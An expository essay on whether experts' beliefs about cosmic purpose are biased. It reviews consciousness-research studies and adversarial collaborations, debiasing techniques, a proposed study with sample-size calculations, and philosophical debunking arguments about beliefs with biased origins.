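Researchers can also ask people to state a standard before they know which side it will help. Suppose philosophers are asked how much physicists' opinions about cosmic purpose should count, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the average answer is 6. The researchers then tell half of the philosophers that most physicists believe in a purpose, tell the other half that most do not, and repeat the question. If the average is now 8 among those who like what they were told and 3 among those who dislike it, the conclusion has influenced their standard.

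That is not necessarily a bias, because people with strong priors have some reason to doubt a source that contradicts them. But someone who thinks both possibilities are equally likely has no such reason, provided that unreliable physicists are equally likely to err in either direction. If undecided people who hope for a purpose still trust physicists more when the physicists share their hope, their priors cannot explain it.

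People may also stick to a standard just to look consistent, which would hide a bias. To avoid this, researchers can ask some people for their standard before revealing the result and ask others only afterwards. The design can show that people apply a standard unevenly, but not what the standard should be.

### Do consciousness researchers' methods predict their conclusions?

Consciousness researchers are also experts on a question that is hard to test, because nobody can directly observe another person's experience. But unlike claims about cosmic purpose, their theories predict some results of brain measurements.

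According to global neuronal workspace theory, we become conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts it widely. In integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system influence one another as a whole, and supporters of the theory think the relevant network is mainly at the back of the brain. In recurrent processing theory, consciousness comes from feedback between brain areas that process what we perceive.

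*The ConTraSt database for analysing and comparing empirical studies of consciousness theories* (Yaron et al., 2022) examined 412 experiments from papers that related their findings to one or more of four leading theories of consciousness. Only 15% of the experiments challenged a theory, and only 7% tested the predictions of more than one.

They then trained a computer program to predict, from an experiment's methods alone, which of the three theories it would support. The program was right 80% of the time, compared with 68% for predictions based only on how often experiments supported each theory. The most useful clue was whether researchers had studied a person's overall state, such as being awake or in dreamless sleep, or awareness of something in particular, such as a face. Of the experiments that supported integrated information theory, 79% studied overall states, while 73% of those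 that supported workspace theory studied awareness of particular things.

This does not show that the researchers were biased, because supporters of different theories may be interested in different aspects of consciousness. When Yaron and colleagues analysed the two types of experiment separately, methods predicted much less. In studies of particular things, the choice of brain-recording technique raised accuracy only from 57% to 63%, and in studies of overall states neither the technique nor the type of task helped significantly.

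The timing of brain activity is weaker evidence of bias than it might seem. Workspace theory predicts later signs of consciousness than recurrent processing theory does. Among experiments designed to test a theory, those supporting workspace theory found these signs after an average of 340 milliseconds, and those supporting recurrent processing theory after 228. But sorting experiments by the theory they supported would produce a gap even if everyone were impartial, because researchers would be unlikely to count an early signal as support for workspace theory. A more worrying result is that the reported timing of a single well-known brain response varied from 130 to 460 milliseconds, which leaves researchers considerable freedom in deciding what fits their theory.

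### An experiment designed by rivals

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and agree in advance on what would count against each side. The Cogitate Consortium organised one to test workspace theory and integrated information theory. Supporters of both theories helped write the plan, which Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published as *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*.

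The results appeared two years later in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They recorded brain activity with fMRI, MEG or electrodes that surgeons had placed inside the skulls of people with epilepsy. The theories' supporters took no part in collecting or analysing the data.

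| | Integrated information theory predicted | Workspace theory predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where activity reveals what a person sees | Mainly the back of the brain | The front as well | Both areas revealed the type of picture. The back clearly revealed which way a face was turned, but the front did so only weakly, and only in MEG |
| Activity while the picture is visible | Lasts as long as the picture, at the back | Brief bursts at the front when the picture appears and disappears | Some sites at the back stayed active. The front responded when the picture appeared, but not when it disappeared |
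| Connections between areas | Lasting synchrony within the back | Brief synchrony between front and back | The agreed measure supported neither. A measure added later found brief connections, including between front and back |

The most serious problem for integrated information theory was the lack of lasting synchrony, and for workspace theory it was the missing second burst. In the main analysis, none of the 655 electrodes at the front recorded the predicted two-burst pattern. Ten electrodes elsewhere did, so the method could detect it.

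### How the theorists responded

Ferrante and colleagues published responses from both sides with the results. Melanie Boly, Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, who support integrated information theory, wrote that the results supported two of their three predictions. They thought the third had failed "quite possibly" because there were too few electrodes in the relevant visual areas (12, compared with 472 at the front of the brain).

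Stanislas Dehaene, who developed workspace theory, emphasised the burst of activity at the front of the brain when pictures appeared. He suggested that participants had started thinking about something else before each picture disappeared, and so never consciously noticed the change. A later commentary, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, adds that the study could not test the theory's central predictions, which concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing, because it used only clearly visible pictures.

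Each side accepted its successes and looked for flaws in the tests it had failed. Biased people would do this, but reasonable people with strong priors might too. The agreement made in advance helps us judge their objections, because we can ask whether each one could have been raised then. The researchers didn't control where the electrodes were placed, so nobody could have known exactly how many would reach the visual areas. But Dehaene could have pointed out beforehand that participants might lose interest in a picture within a second. He may still be right, and he proposed testing this by having the object pass behind a screen, to make its disappearance more interesting.

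Other researchers were divided too. The New York Times (2025) reported that 124 experts signed a letter criticising the experiment and calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. Joel Snyder, one of the critics, said other theories could have led to the same predictions. The consortium partly agrees, and considers the failed predictions more informative than the successful ones. Hakwan Lau, who has his own theory of consciousness, told the newspaper the results did not seem to have affected either theory. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thought the most we can hope for is that "other people may change their minds".

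The dispute continues. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* concludes that neither theory's central prediction survived intact. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test both theories in monkeys and mice.

### Considering the opposite

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed that several biases arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with what they believe. They tested this by studying how people assess new evidence about social issues and check their impressions of someone's personality. Prompting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be fair.

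Later results are less clear. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, a similar prompt reduced the influence of a high starting figure on people's ratings of a supplier by about 0.3 standard deviations on three of five measures. The effects on the other two were not significant, and the three positive results were significant only in a one-sided test.

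People may also need help to think of good counterarguments. Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, tested ways to stop people from believing a study's results after learning that the study was invented. Some participants wrote three arguments for the opposite conclusion, while others received three ready-made ones. According to *Enhancing misinformation correction*, supplying counterarguments works better than asking people to invent explanations for both possibilities beforehand. A philosopher might therefore learn more from a capable opponent than from imagining one. This could be one reason asking philosophers to reflect on both sides did not reduce order effects.

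The technique may change people's answers without making them more accurate. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* suggests that people who consider an alternative may simply settle on an answer between it and their original one. If the evidence justified 90% confidence that there is a cosmic purpose, or that there is none, dropping to 70% would be a mistake.

### Blind analysis, preregistration and adversarial collaboration

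In a blind analysis, researchers choose their methods before they can see which result each choice would give. In a study of believers and atheists, for example, a colleague could hide which group was which until the team had chosen whom to exclude and which statistical test to use. This prevents researchers from choosing the analysis that gives the answer they want, but they could still ask a biased question or interpret the result unfairly. Ferrante and colleagues used a related safeguard for the fMRI and MEG data, refining their methods on a third of the participants before applying them to the rest.

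Preregistration means recording the plan before seeing the data. Some indirect evidence suggests that committing to predictions helps. Yaron and colleagues found that experiments designed to test a theory challenged it more often than experiments in which researchers used the theory only afterwards to explain their results. But researchers who design such tests may be more critical to begin with, and many of them probably did not preregister.

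Researchers can still depart from a preregistered plan, but readers can see when they do. Ferrante and colleagues planned to measure synchrony only at sites that stayed active for as long as a picture was shown, but they relaxed this rule because they had too few electrodes. They also added a second measure of connections after the first had supported neither theory. The second measure produced workspace theory's best result on connections, and readers who know it was added afterwards can give that result less weight.

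An adversarial collaboration adds people who have a motive to find faults in the plan while there is still time to correct them. The process is slow. The Cogitate researchers began planning in 2018 and published their results in 2025. They also had no formal way to combine successes and failures into an overall score. Another collaboration, Intrepid, plans to do this by comparing how well each theory's registered predictions fit the data, using Bayesian statistics, as *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* explains.

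Believers and atheists might agree on an experiment to test whether people fairly judge arguments about the universe's purpose, even though they could probably not agree on one to test whether the universe has a purpose.

### A proposed study of experts

The following proposed study would test whether experts judge an argument's validity by whether they agree with its conclusion about cosmic purpose.

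1. Researchers recruit philosophers with PhDs, and academics with PhDs in other subjects for comparison. Both groups include equal numbers of believers and disbelievers in a cosmic purpose, from several specialisms.
2. A month before the experiment, participants estimate the probability that the universe has a purpose. They also say how much they would like it to have one. The researchers mix these questions with others, about free will for example, to disguise the topic.
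3. Each participant judges whether the conclusions of 12 arguments about cosmic purpose follow from their premises. Half of the arguments are valid. The researchers randomly decide whether all 12 conclusions agree or disagree with the participant's belief.
4. Everyone also judges 12 control arguments of the same forms. Some have neutral conclusions about an invented plant, and others have plainly true or false ones, such as "whales are mammals" or "whales are fish".

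The main result would be the difference between the two randomised groups in how many of the 12 arguments they called valid. The control arguments would show which participants call almost everything valid, and whether experts make the same mistake about whales. If they do, the bias would not be specific to cosmic purpose.

The researchers could separate confirmation bias from motivated reasoning by studying people whose beliefs and wishes conflict, such as atheists who would like there to be a purpose. Their beliefs would probably be responsible if these atheists favoured arguments against purpose, and their wishes if they favoured arguments for it. This comparison would be weaker than the main one because researchers cannot assign wishes at random.

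If the main result showed a bias, a smaller group could repeat the task during MEG. Researchers would train a computer program to use brain activity to tell valid control arguments from invalid ones, then apply it to the arguments about purpose. If the program worked equally well for agreeable and disagreeable conclusions but people's answers were still biased, their brains would probably be registering validity without fully using it. Nobody knows whether such a program could work for arguments, so this part is optional.

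It would count against the bias if the two randomised groups called almost equal numbers of arguments valid, with a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude a difference that matters. It would also count against the bias if believers and disbelievers both accepted more arguments for purpose than against it, which would suggest a problem with the wording. But if philosophers judged nearly every argument correctly, the study would show only that they are good at logic, so the researchers would need to check beforehand that the arguments were hard enough.

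### How many experts the study would need

Suppose the bias is small, at 0.2 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen agreeable conclusions would have the higher score only about 56% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting such a difference at the usual 5% threshold, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² ÷ d² = 2 × 7.85 ÷ 0.2² ≈ 393

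Here *d* is the difference in standard deviations, 1.960 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. Halving the effect quadruples the number:

| Size of the bias (standard deviations) | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 126 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 350 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 786 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 3,140 |

With only 50 people per group, the study would detect a bias of 0.2 about 17% of the time, so failing to detect one would be weak evidence that it doesn't exist. With 393 per group, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.14 on either side of the estimate, so an interval centered on zero would exclude a bias of 0.2.

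A sample of 786 philosophers would equal 44% of the number who completed the 2020 PhilPapers survey. Half of them would have to believe in a cosmic purpose, although fewer than a fifth of the survey's respondents endorsed theism. Researchers could reduce the total to about 590 by using the control arguments to adjust for differences in logical ability, if control scores correlated at 0.5 with scores on the main task. Showing everyone both kinds of conclusion could reduce it to about 200, if scores on the two kinds also correlated at 0.5, but participants might then guess the aim and try to look consistent.

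Testing whether philosophers are less biased than other academics would be much harder, because researchers would have to compare the size of the bias in both. If the bias were 0.2 in other academics and zero in philosophers, the basic design would need four groups of 785, including 1,570 philosophers. If training only halved the bias, to 0.1, the study would need 6,280 philosophers, which is more than 80% of those invited to take the PhilPapers survey. A study of realistic size could show whether philosophers have this bias, but probably not whether their training has reduced it.

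## What a biased origin shows about a belief

If a study like the one just proposed found that experts are biased about cosmic purpose, we still would not know whether the universe has a purpose. The finding might give the experts a reason to doubt their own beliefs, but philosophers disagree about how strong that reason would be.

### The debunking argument

Debunking arguments usually take this form:

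1. A certain process caused the belief.
2. The process would have caused the belief whether or not it was true.
3. A belief with such a cause and no independent support is unjustified.
4. So if this belief has no independent support, it is unjustified.

The idea is ancient. *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (Srinivasan, 2019) quotes the Greek philosopher Xenophanes, who remarked that if horses could paint, they would give their gods the bodies of horses. He was suggesting that the Greeks believed in human-like gods only because they were human. Freud later proposed that people turn to a heavenly father once they realise their own fathers can't protect them from death. *Reformed Epistemology and Naturalistic Explanations of Religious Belief* (Baker-Hytch, 2014) notes that Freud and other early critics of religion relied largely on speculation, whereas recent critics can cite experiments.

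Suppose Clara believes in a cosmic purpose. A critic might say that her belief comes from people's tendency to see purposes in nature, even in rain and rocks, and that she would have had the same tendency in a universe without a purpose. The critic concludes that her belief is unjustified if she has nothing else to go on, but Clara can challenge every step of this argument.

### Did the tendency cause her belief?

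Experiments on groups can't show what caused one person's belief. Suppose 60 of 100 people who readily see purposes in nature believe in a cosmic purpose, compared with 50 of 100 people without this tendency. Even if the tendency accounts for the whole difference and never turns anyone away from the belief, about 50 of the 60 believers would have believed without it, and Clara could be one of them.

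The original cause of a belief may also differ from the reason someone holds it now. *The Epistemology of Genealogies* (McBrayer, 2018) gives the example of the chemist August Kekulé, who dreamt of a snake devouring its own tail and came to believe that the benzene molecule is a ring. He later confirmed this by experiment, and the dream is no reason to reject his experiments. Clara may likewise have absorbed her belief as a child and now hold it because of arguments she has studied.

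### Would she have believed it anyway?

The claim that a process is indifferent to the truth is really a claim about a likelihood ratio. Suppose a process produces belief in a cosmic purpose with a probability of 0.8 if there is a purpose and 0.8 if there isn't. The ratio is 1, so the fact that people believe is no evidence either way. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the fact is weak evidence for a purpose, and if they are 0.6 and 0.8, it is weak evidence against one:

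| Chance of believing if there is a purpose | Chance of believing if there is none | Likelihood ratio | A prior of 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 57% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 43% |

McBrayer illustrates the difference with a car whose fuel gauge reads "full". If the wire to the gauge is broken, the reading is no reason to think that the tank is full or that it is empty. If the gauge's float is reversed, so that the gauge reads "full" when the tank is empty, the same reading is a reason to think the tank is empty. Philosophers say that the broken wire *undercuts* the driver's belief that the tank is full, by removing the reason for it. The reversed float also *rebuts* the belief, by providing a reason to think it false. Most debunking arguments could at best undercut a belief, because critics rarely claim that the process behind it favours falsehoods.

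A mechanic can test a fuel gauge by checking the tank, but nobody can test belief in a purpose by comparing universes that have one with universes that don't. The critic therefore has to argue for how likely people would be to believe in a purpose if the universe had one, and how likely if it didn't. An evolutionary explanation of why people look for purposes might show that belief would be common in a universe without one, but it wouldn't show how common belief would be if God had made the universe.

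A theist can say that God gave people the tendency so that they would recognise the truth. The theologian John Calvin thought God had implanted an awareness of divinity in everyone. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga has used this idea to argue that if God exists, belief in God can be knowledge even if the believer has no argument for it. On his view, knowledge requires the right kind of connection between a belief and the truth, but the believer need not be able to show that the connection exists.

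This reply can protect Clara's belief without making its popularity strong evidence. If people would have an 80% chance of believing that the universe has a purpose even if it had none, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, even if everyone would believe it when it was true. Someone who started out 50% confident that the universe has a purpose should become no more than 56% confident.

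The reply also assumes that God exists, which is part of the dispute. But a critic who assumes that no God designed the tendency has the same problem. Srinivasan explains that neutral ground is hard to find. A critic might tell her that she holds feminist beliefs only because of her education. She would answer that she bases them on reflection about women's experiences, not on a habit of believing whatever she was taught. People are likely to rely on what they already think of feminism to decide which description of her method is right. Similarly, Clara may say that she uses a God-given sense, while her critic says that she sees purposes everywhere.

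According to Baker-Hytch, the best debunking argument starts from the fact that the processes behind religious belief lead people in different cultures to incompatible conclusions. Many of those conclusions must be false, whichever religion is true. He thinks this argument might show that beliefs dependent on a particular culture are not knowledge. But he argues that people could still know there is a personal creator, if there is one, because humans are naturally disposed to believe this whatever their culture.

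Belief in a cosmic purpose may be general enough to escape in the same way. But a tendency that also leads children to say rocks are pointy so that animals can scratch themselves does not seem very accurate. A theist could answer that eyesight is reliable despite optical illusions, but we can check eyesight, unlike a sense of cosmic purpose.

### Does she have other support?

Someone who concludes that Clara's belief is false because it has a bad origin commits the genetic fallacy, a term Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel introduced in 1934. A few years later, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach insisted that how someone arrived at a theory is a separate question from whether the theory is justified. According to Srinivasan, he seems to have been responding to the Nazis, who condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his.

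McBrayer denies that any such fallacy exists, because a belief's origin can be evidence about its truth. A belief from a source that produces 90% true beliefs is probably true, just as a marble from an urn of 90% white marbles is probably white. This is right, but it doesn't justify inferring that a belief is false because its source is merely indifferent to the truth.

Clara may also have good arguments that do not depend on the tendency to see purposes, but she would need to check that they are independent of it. In *Intuitions and Arguments*, De Cruz and De Smedt (2017) argue that the main arguments for God rely on intuitions that develop early in childhood. An argument from design relies on our sense that complex, useful things have designers, so it is poor support for someone who suspects that this sense has misled her. Another argument assumes that whatever begins to exist has a cause.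 People are usually right to look for causes, for instance after a plane crash, but it is unclear whether this intuition is reliable when applied to the universe as a whole.

Philosophers call this the generality problem. Clara's intuition has a good record if we classify it with all judgements about causes, but a worse one if we classify it with judgements about things far outside everyday experience, because ordinary intuitions about causes fail in quantum mechanics. Psychological findings don't determine which record we should use.

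### Irrelevant influences

In 1961, the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford instead of Harvard. He later noticed that Oxford graduates of his generation tended to accept a distinction between statements true by definition and statements true because of how the world is. Harvard graduates tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen found it disturbing that he might accept the distinction because he had gone to Oxford.

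Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, defines an irrelevant influence as something that influenced a person's belief but does not bear on its truth. Such influences are everywhere, and many are harmless. For example, the philosopher Roger White would not believe that Hume was born in 1711 if he had never studied philosophy. His choice to study philosophy has no bearing on when Hume was born, but it gives him no reason to doubt the date.

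Vavova uses an imagined experiment to explain when an influence on a belief matters. You watch a video, read some data about pet therapy and become convinced that it relieves the suffering of chronically ill elderly patients. The researchers then reveal that hidden images in the video led half of the participants to misread the data, but they won't tell you which half you were in. You should now be less confident. You can't argue that because pet therapy works and you believe it works, you must have been in the unaffected half, since that argument relies on the belief in doubt.

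Suppose the data justify 90% confidence if you read them properly, and that you should fall back to 50% if you didn't. If there is an even chance of each, your confidence should be:

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%

With only a 10% chance that you misread the data, it should be 86%. If the hidden images were merely possible, as they are in any video, you would have almost no reason to change your mind.

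Vavova concludes that you should revise a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken. An independent reason doesn't rely on the disputed belief or the arguments for it. She rejects the stricter rule that you must revise a belief unless you have independent reason to think you are *not* mistaken. Nobody could meet that standard for every belief, because we can't independently prove that our whole experience is not an illusion.

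Whether Clara's upbringing undermines her belief in cosmic purpose depends on how she regards the people who formed the opposite belief. Suppose she thinks she would have rejected cosmic purpose if she had grown up with the atheists next door, and that their home was just as good a place to think about the question. Then at least one household leads people to a false belief, and she has no independent reason to think it is her neighbours'. She would have some reason if she knew that they punished their children for asking about religion.

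Vavova also considers someone whose every belief rests on the one in dispute. Her rule would not require this person to revise anything, because they would have no independent beliefs with which to judge whether they were mistaken. But the rule would exempt few people on these grounds, even among those whose religion or philosophy shapes everything they think. A devout believer and a committed materialist can both understand an experiment on bias without first deciding whether God exists.

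Some philosophers hope to avoid the problem by accepting that the same evidence can justify more than one conclusion, a view held by most philosophers in the PhilPapers survey. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, argues that certain worries about upbringing then disappear. If belief and disbelief were both reasonable responses to the evidence, Clara could accept that her childhood had determined which one she adopted. Vavova replies that an influence might also have led Clara to violate her own standards of evidence. For example, if she thinks anecdotes are poor evidence, she can't reasonably make an exception for comforting ones.

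### Suspiciously convenient beliefs

A wish is a particularly worrying irrelevant influence on belief. In *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, Worsnip describes a billionaire who sincerely believes that income tax is theft and can defend that belief with sophisticated arguments. Worsnip argues that the belief's convenience is some evidence of motivated reasoning, which is some evidence that the belief is irrational. The billionaire should therefore be less confident in the belief but need not give it up.

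White objects that disagreement alone may be the reason for doubt. If intelligent people disagree about taxation, he thinks that discovering their opinions match their interests adds no further reason for doubt. Worsnip answers that the match makes it more likely that *both* sides have reasoned badly. He cites Avnur and Scott-Kakures, who also replied to White, among the philosophers who think that evidence of one's own irrationality should affect one's beliefs.

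Opponents say that people should follow good arguments, however convenient the conclusion. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that people who discover that their upbringing inclined them towards a well-supported belief can simply count themselves lucky. But motivated reasoning makes bad arguments seem good, so this advice is hardest to follow when people want to believe the conclusion.

It is also unclear what is wrong with motivated reasoning when it does no obvious damage. Ellis (2022), in *Motivated reasoning and the ethics of belief*, asks whether it always violates the standards for good belief and, when it does, how. Worsnip discusses two hard cases. In one, someone reads only the evidence that suits them but judges it correctly, so their belief fits the evidence they have. Philosophers disagree about whether that belief is irrational. In the other, a wish leads someone to accept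 arguments that happen to be excellent. This could be true of a bereaved father who believes in a cosmic purpose, or of a woman who left a strict church and believes in none. Neither could tell by introspection whether their wish had led them to good arguments, so each still has some reason to be less confident.

### Using bias to dismiss opponents

Dormandy (2018), in *Resolving Religious Disagreements*, uses "bias" more broadly, to mean any mental association that inclines people to think a certain way, including ones that usually lead to the truth. For instance, people tend to believe someone who smiles at them. This usually works, but it can mislead a traveller where people would rather smile and give wrong directions than refuse to help.

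Atheists and believers both have what Dormandy calls error theories, which explain why other people disagree. An atheist may say that belief in God comes from unreliable psychological processes, and a Christian may say that sin has damaged atheists' ability to recognise God. Dormandy accepts that one of these theories might be true, and objects only to assuming in advance that they explain every disagreement or that the other side can have no insights.

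Dormandy compares three policies for weighing evidence about religion. The first gives most weight to evidence that any competent person could examine and that doesn't presuppose an answer. The second gives more weight to evidence that fails this test, such as a sense of God's presence that only some people have. The third weights both kinds about equally, and Dormandy thinks it is the best way for people to resolve religious disagreements.

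If we ignore private experiences, we assume that they are unreliable, which is one of the points in dispute. But experiments on false insights give us a reason not to weigh every powerful feeling as heavily as public evidence. Whatever weight we choose, we should also give it to an atheist's overwhelming sense that the universe is indifferent to us.

### The argument applies to disbelief and to its own users

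Suppose a man becomes depressed and concludes that life is meaningless. A critic could say that his mood caused the belief, that it would have done so even if life were meaningful, and that he has no other grounds for it. If reasons like these make Clara's belief unjustified, they make his unjustified too. The same is true of someone who denies that there is a cosmic purpose only because everyone in their department does.

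Another mistake is to treat a successful argument against one side as support for the other. Losing her only reason to believe in a purpose would not give Clara a reason to believe there is none. Marsh made the same point about Benatar's claim that people overrate their lives.

Debunking arguments can also undermine the beliefs of those who use them. Some philosophers say that a belief is knowledge only if the believer could not easily have been wrong, and argue that moral and religious beliefs fail this test because people could easily have grown up with different ones. Srinivasan points out that someone is much more likely to accept this principle if they recently studied philosophy at Oxford. If a contingent origin is enough to undermine a belief, it also undermines belief in the principle. Moral and religious beliefs might still not be knowledge, but the argument would give us little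 reason to think so.

Plantinga makes a similar objection to explanations that rely on unguided evolution. If evolution shaped our minds to help us reproduce, not to find the truth, he argues, we can't trust any of our beliefs, including belief in unguided evolution. One answer is that false beliefs about cliffs and predators get people killed, so evolution would favour fairly accurate beliefs about them, but no similar pressure would have corrected mistakes about cosmic purpose. A critic who argues this way can doubt Clara's belief without having to doubt all our other beliefs.

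People who accuse others of bias may also be biased. In *The Puzzle of Motivated Reasoning*, Yim notes that we tend to accuse opponents of bias because we assume we are right and notice no bias in ourselves. Yim thinks we can't coherently make this accusation while accepting that some biases are unconscious and that our factual knowledge depends on other people. That seems too strong, because we can sometimes find independent evidence of someone's bias, such as a double standard in their published work.

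Even philosophers' theories about bias can be convenient for the people who hold them. Worsnip imagines a religious philosopher who argues that irrelevant influences on belief don't matter, which helps her keep her faith. A philosopher who dislikes religion could find it equally convenient to argue that these influences matter a great deal.

### Lower confidence, re-examination or suspension

The right response depends on how much of a belief's support is in doubt. If a belief rests entirely on a source with no connection to the truth, suspending judgement makes sense, though this doesn't necessarily mean settling on 50%. A driver with a broken fuel gauge who filled the tank an hour ago should still think it is nearly full. Likewise, if Clara stops treating her sense of purpose as evidence, she should return to the probability her other evidence supports.

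If a bias is only probable, or affects only part of the evidence, a person should adjust her confidence in proportion. The adjustment may go in either direction. A believer who is so afraid of wishful thinking that she discounts every argument for purpose should become more confident. Vavova acknowledges that people sometimes can't correct a belief because they don't know how an influence has affected them.

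Re-examining the arguments can reveal specific mistakes, but if Clara does it alone, the same bias may affect her again. De Cruz and De Smedt think debate helps because opponents look harder for weaknesses. For example, the older argument from design compared living things with machines. After evolution gave critics a better explanation of living things, some defenders of design turned to the physical conditions that make life possible, which natural selection can't explain. Debate works less well when most participants share the same assumptions, as in the philosophy of religion. Clara's background may also have shaped whom she listens to. *Should We Be Genealogically Anxious?* (2023) describes how networks of attention and trust influence what people believe.

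Clara can lower her confidence straight away and then look for the mistake. If she finds that she counted one argument twice because she liked it, she should count it once and not lower her confidence any further for that mistake.
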